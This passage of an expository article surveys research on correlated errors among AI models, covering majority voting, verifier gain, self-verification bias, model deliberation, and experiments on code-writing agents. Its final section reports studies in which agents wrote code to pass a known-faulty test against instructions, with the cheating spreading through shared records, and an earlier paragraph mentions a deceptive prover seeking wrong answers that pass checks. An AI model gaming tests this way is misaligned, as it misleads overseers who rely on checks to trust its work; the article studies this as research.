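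Voting in groups of three removes any failure that only one member makes, so nearly all of the 230 disappeared. But a group still fails on the 419 shared inputs if it includes at least two of the 18 programs with the shared fault, as 5,406 groups (31%) do. The average is therefore 0.31 × 419, or about 131 failures, not much better than the 157 for a single program. If more than half of the programs had shared the fault, voting would have made these failures more common.

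The main fault was a mistake in geometry. Part of the specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the first circle has radius 2.5 and the second has radius 2. A faulty program would therefore wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.2. This mistake occurred in all three programming languages. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 87 paired programs from different agent systems.

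In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of tasks, using twelve models and 224 programming problems. They first discarded programs that failed three basic tests. The remaining programs passed every further test 88% of the time, and votes among five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, than on ordinary inputs.

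### The arithmetic of a five-way vote

Suppose five models vote on whether an answer is correct, and each is wrong with probability p. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which adds up the chances of three, four and five errors. With p = 0.2, this is 5.8%, so voting removes more than two thirds of the errors.

Now suppose that with probability c the models all give the same verdict for a shared reason, such as a mistake in their training data, and that otherwise they err independently. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.2c + 0.058(1 − c). Here c is also the correlation between any two models' errors.

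| Correlation c | Majority wrong | All five wrong | Share of unanimous votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 9.3% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.9% | 10.0% | 15.1% |
| 0.75 | 16.4% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Correlated errors reduce the reliability of unanimous votes the most, and those are the votes users are most likely to trust. About one unanimous vote in 1,000 is wrong when errors are independent, compared with about one in seven when their correlation is 0.5.

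The correlation alone does not determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose instead that each question has its own error rate, the same for all five models, and that most questions are either very easy or very hard. If these rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8, the average error is still 20% and the correlation is still 0.5, but the majority is wrong 17.9% of the time instead of 12.9%.

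In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied a rule-based verifier that marked eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics questions. The verifier's errors on the eight answers had a correlation of 0.53. By a common rule of thumb, n checks with correlation c are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones, so the eight verdicts carried about as much information as 1.7 independent verdicts. One reason may be that the eight answers often had the same format, such as a fraction that the verifier could not read, though some questions may also have been harder to mark. Xin also cites a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine AI judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

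Even with independent errors, voting helps only if most verdicts are right. In a simulation in *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), five-way voting raised accuracy from 66% to 77% when each verdict had a 35% chance of being wrong, but lowered it from 36% to 24% when that chance was 65%.

### Do rival models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, largely on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, HELM, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement on errors was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Users who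 pick the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct, so near-unanimous agreement was good evidence of a faulty answer key in these cases. But there were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, and the official answers to most of those were correct.

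Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because an unlikely event surprises every forecaster, but this also raises the correlation among people.

### Verifiers that accept their own errors

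When a model judges an answer instead of voting, its usefulness depends on whether it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures this by "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. If a solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones will accept 54 right and 12 wrong answers out of every 100. The accepted answers are 82% accurate, so the gain is 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 95% of right answers but 80% of wrong ones, the gain is only 4 points.

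Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers, slightly more from checking related models' answers, and most from checking answers from a different model family. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when the solver's answers resembled their own. Better solvers were better at verifying other families' answers but not their own. One reason may be that some newer models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 answers and 73% of DeepSeek answers, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

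Gains were larger for Sudoku, logical formulas and school mathematics than for factual questions. A filled-in Sudoku grid can be checked against the rules without solving the puzzle, whereas checking a fact usually requires knowing it. Lu and colleagues say that matrix products have no such shortcut, but Freivalds' test can check a product faster than recomputing it.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on questions about medical images, using six small vision-language models. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh context and accepted 71% of the wrong ones. The models also judged one another's wrong answers without knowing who had written them. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. For example,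 a model that accepted 60% of another model's errors would accept 78% to 93% of comparable errors of its own.

Even when a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79% of the time. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check, in which the model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A fresh instance then reports that detail without seeing either answer, and its report determines which answer is kept. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that re-solved the question without seeing the answer. The check resembles the colouring check, in which the second prover also answers a small question without knowing why the verifier is asking. But the same model chooses and reports the detail,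 so it can still make mistakes in both steps.

### A fresh context or a different model

Reviewers of code and documents can ask the same model again in a new session or ask a different model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two Claude reviews in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%.

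This doesn't show that the improvement came from using two different models. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could have been due to chance. A weaker outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. Starting a fresh session also made little difference. Claude's F1 score was 28.6 out of 100 in a new session and 27.1 in the conversation where it had written the material, which could also have been due to chance.

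Song describes other weaknesses in the data. No raw output remains from the Claude reviews. An unaudited program matched each reviewer's findings to the planted errors, partly by searching for Korean keywords. Because 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

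A correct verdict helps only if it affects the final answer. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied what models do when a tool or user supplies an answer, using twelve open models and more than ten million trials. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, but the correct answer is 127.

They describe the result with a formula. Let q(y) be the probability that the model would give answer y without help. After someone supplies an answer v, the model gives y with probability proportional to

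q(y)ʷ × B(y),

where B(y) is a boost for the supplied answer v and equals 1 for all others. A model that updated its beliefs by the laws of probability would have w = 1. In arithmetic, Kawada and Kellis measured values between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they had already worked out.

The formula shows why a model's own typical errors are the most persuasive to it. Suppose a model would answer 127 with probability 0.80, 137 with probability 0.15 and 138 with probability 0.01, with w = 0.5 and a boost of 10. If the calculator reports 137, the odds of the model answering 137 rather than 127 are (0.15/0.80)^0.5 × 10, or 4.3 to 1. If the calculator reports 138, the odds of 138 over 127 are only 1.1 to 1. A second instance of the same model is likely to make errors like 137.

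Kawada and Kellis also asked the models to judge supplied answers in a separate task. Some problems required a set of values that satisfied a logical formula, which a model can check by substitution. Models that had correctly rejected an invalid set still used it in 93–100% of cases when it was suggested to them while they were solving the problem. One model rejected every invalid set and then used them all. As with models that misreport a solver's verdict, the remedy is to have an ordinary program act on the check, here by discarding any answer that fails.

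### Deliberation as a filter

In the deliberation experiments described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the GPQA Diamond questions. *Trust but Verify* reports that 84.2% of the answers Haiku accepted without a change were correct, or 89.9% when Haiku had to raise at least one challenge before accepting. Both figures are lower than the one Zhang and colleagues report.

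Asking Sonnet the same question eight times worked about as well. All eight runs agreed on 142 of the 198 questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. The stricter deliberation accepted 129 answers. The two methods made partly different mistakes, so combining them was more accurate than using either alone. Of the 107 answers that passed both tests, 103 were correct.

Someone with many similar questions could use this combination to decide which answers to send to an expert. About 4% of the answers that passed would still be wrong, provided the new questions resembled the old ones. But the combination puts no limit on the chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. Four wrong answers passed both eight-way agreement and cross-examination, and a deceptive prover could look for more like them. *Trust but Verify* assumes that the prover honestly defends its best answer.

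Using a separate verifier also helped. When Sonnet played both roles in a single reply, it accepted every answer unless its instructions required a challenge. With that requirement, the answers it accepted were 14 percentage points more accurate than the rest. When Haiku was the verifier and had the same requirement, the gap was 29 points.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the value of acceptance depended heavily on the pair of models:

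| Prover and verifier | All answers correct | Accepted answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 59.0% |

Even with the strongest pair, 41% of accepted answers were wrong. In mathematics, 77% of the answers that Gemini accepted were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. In engineering, the figures were 31% and 56%, though there were only 25 questions. Calculating the gap between the two figures requires knowing which answers are correct. Users with new questions therefore can't use a shrinking gap as a sign that the questions are too hard for the verifier, although *Trust but Verify* suggests they can.

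### When agents see one another's work

The studies so far measure how models behave when they answer or review, but sharing the results can change that behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

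When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The cheating rate for agents working alone would therefore have been a very poor guide to how the same model behaved in a team. The effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

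Cheating spread through larger groups even without the word "accepted". In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents that the test was faulty reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem, so the behaviour did not always carry over to new work.

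Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. In teams of seven with an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated. This suggests that hiding rejected submissions from agents that are still working could reduce imitation. It would also restore some of the isolation that multi-prover proofs require.
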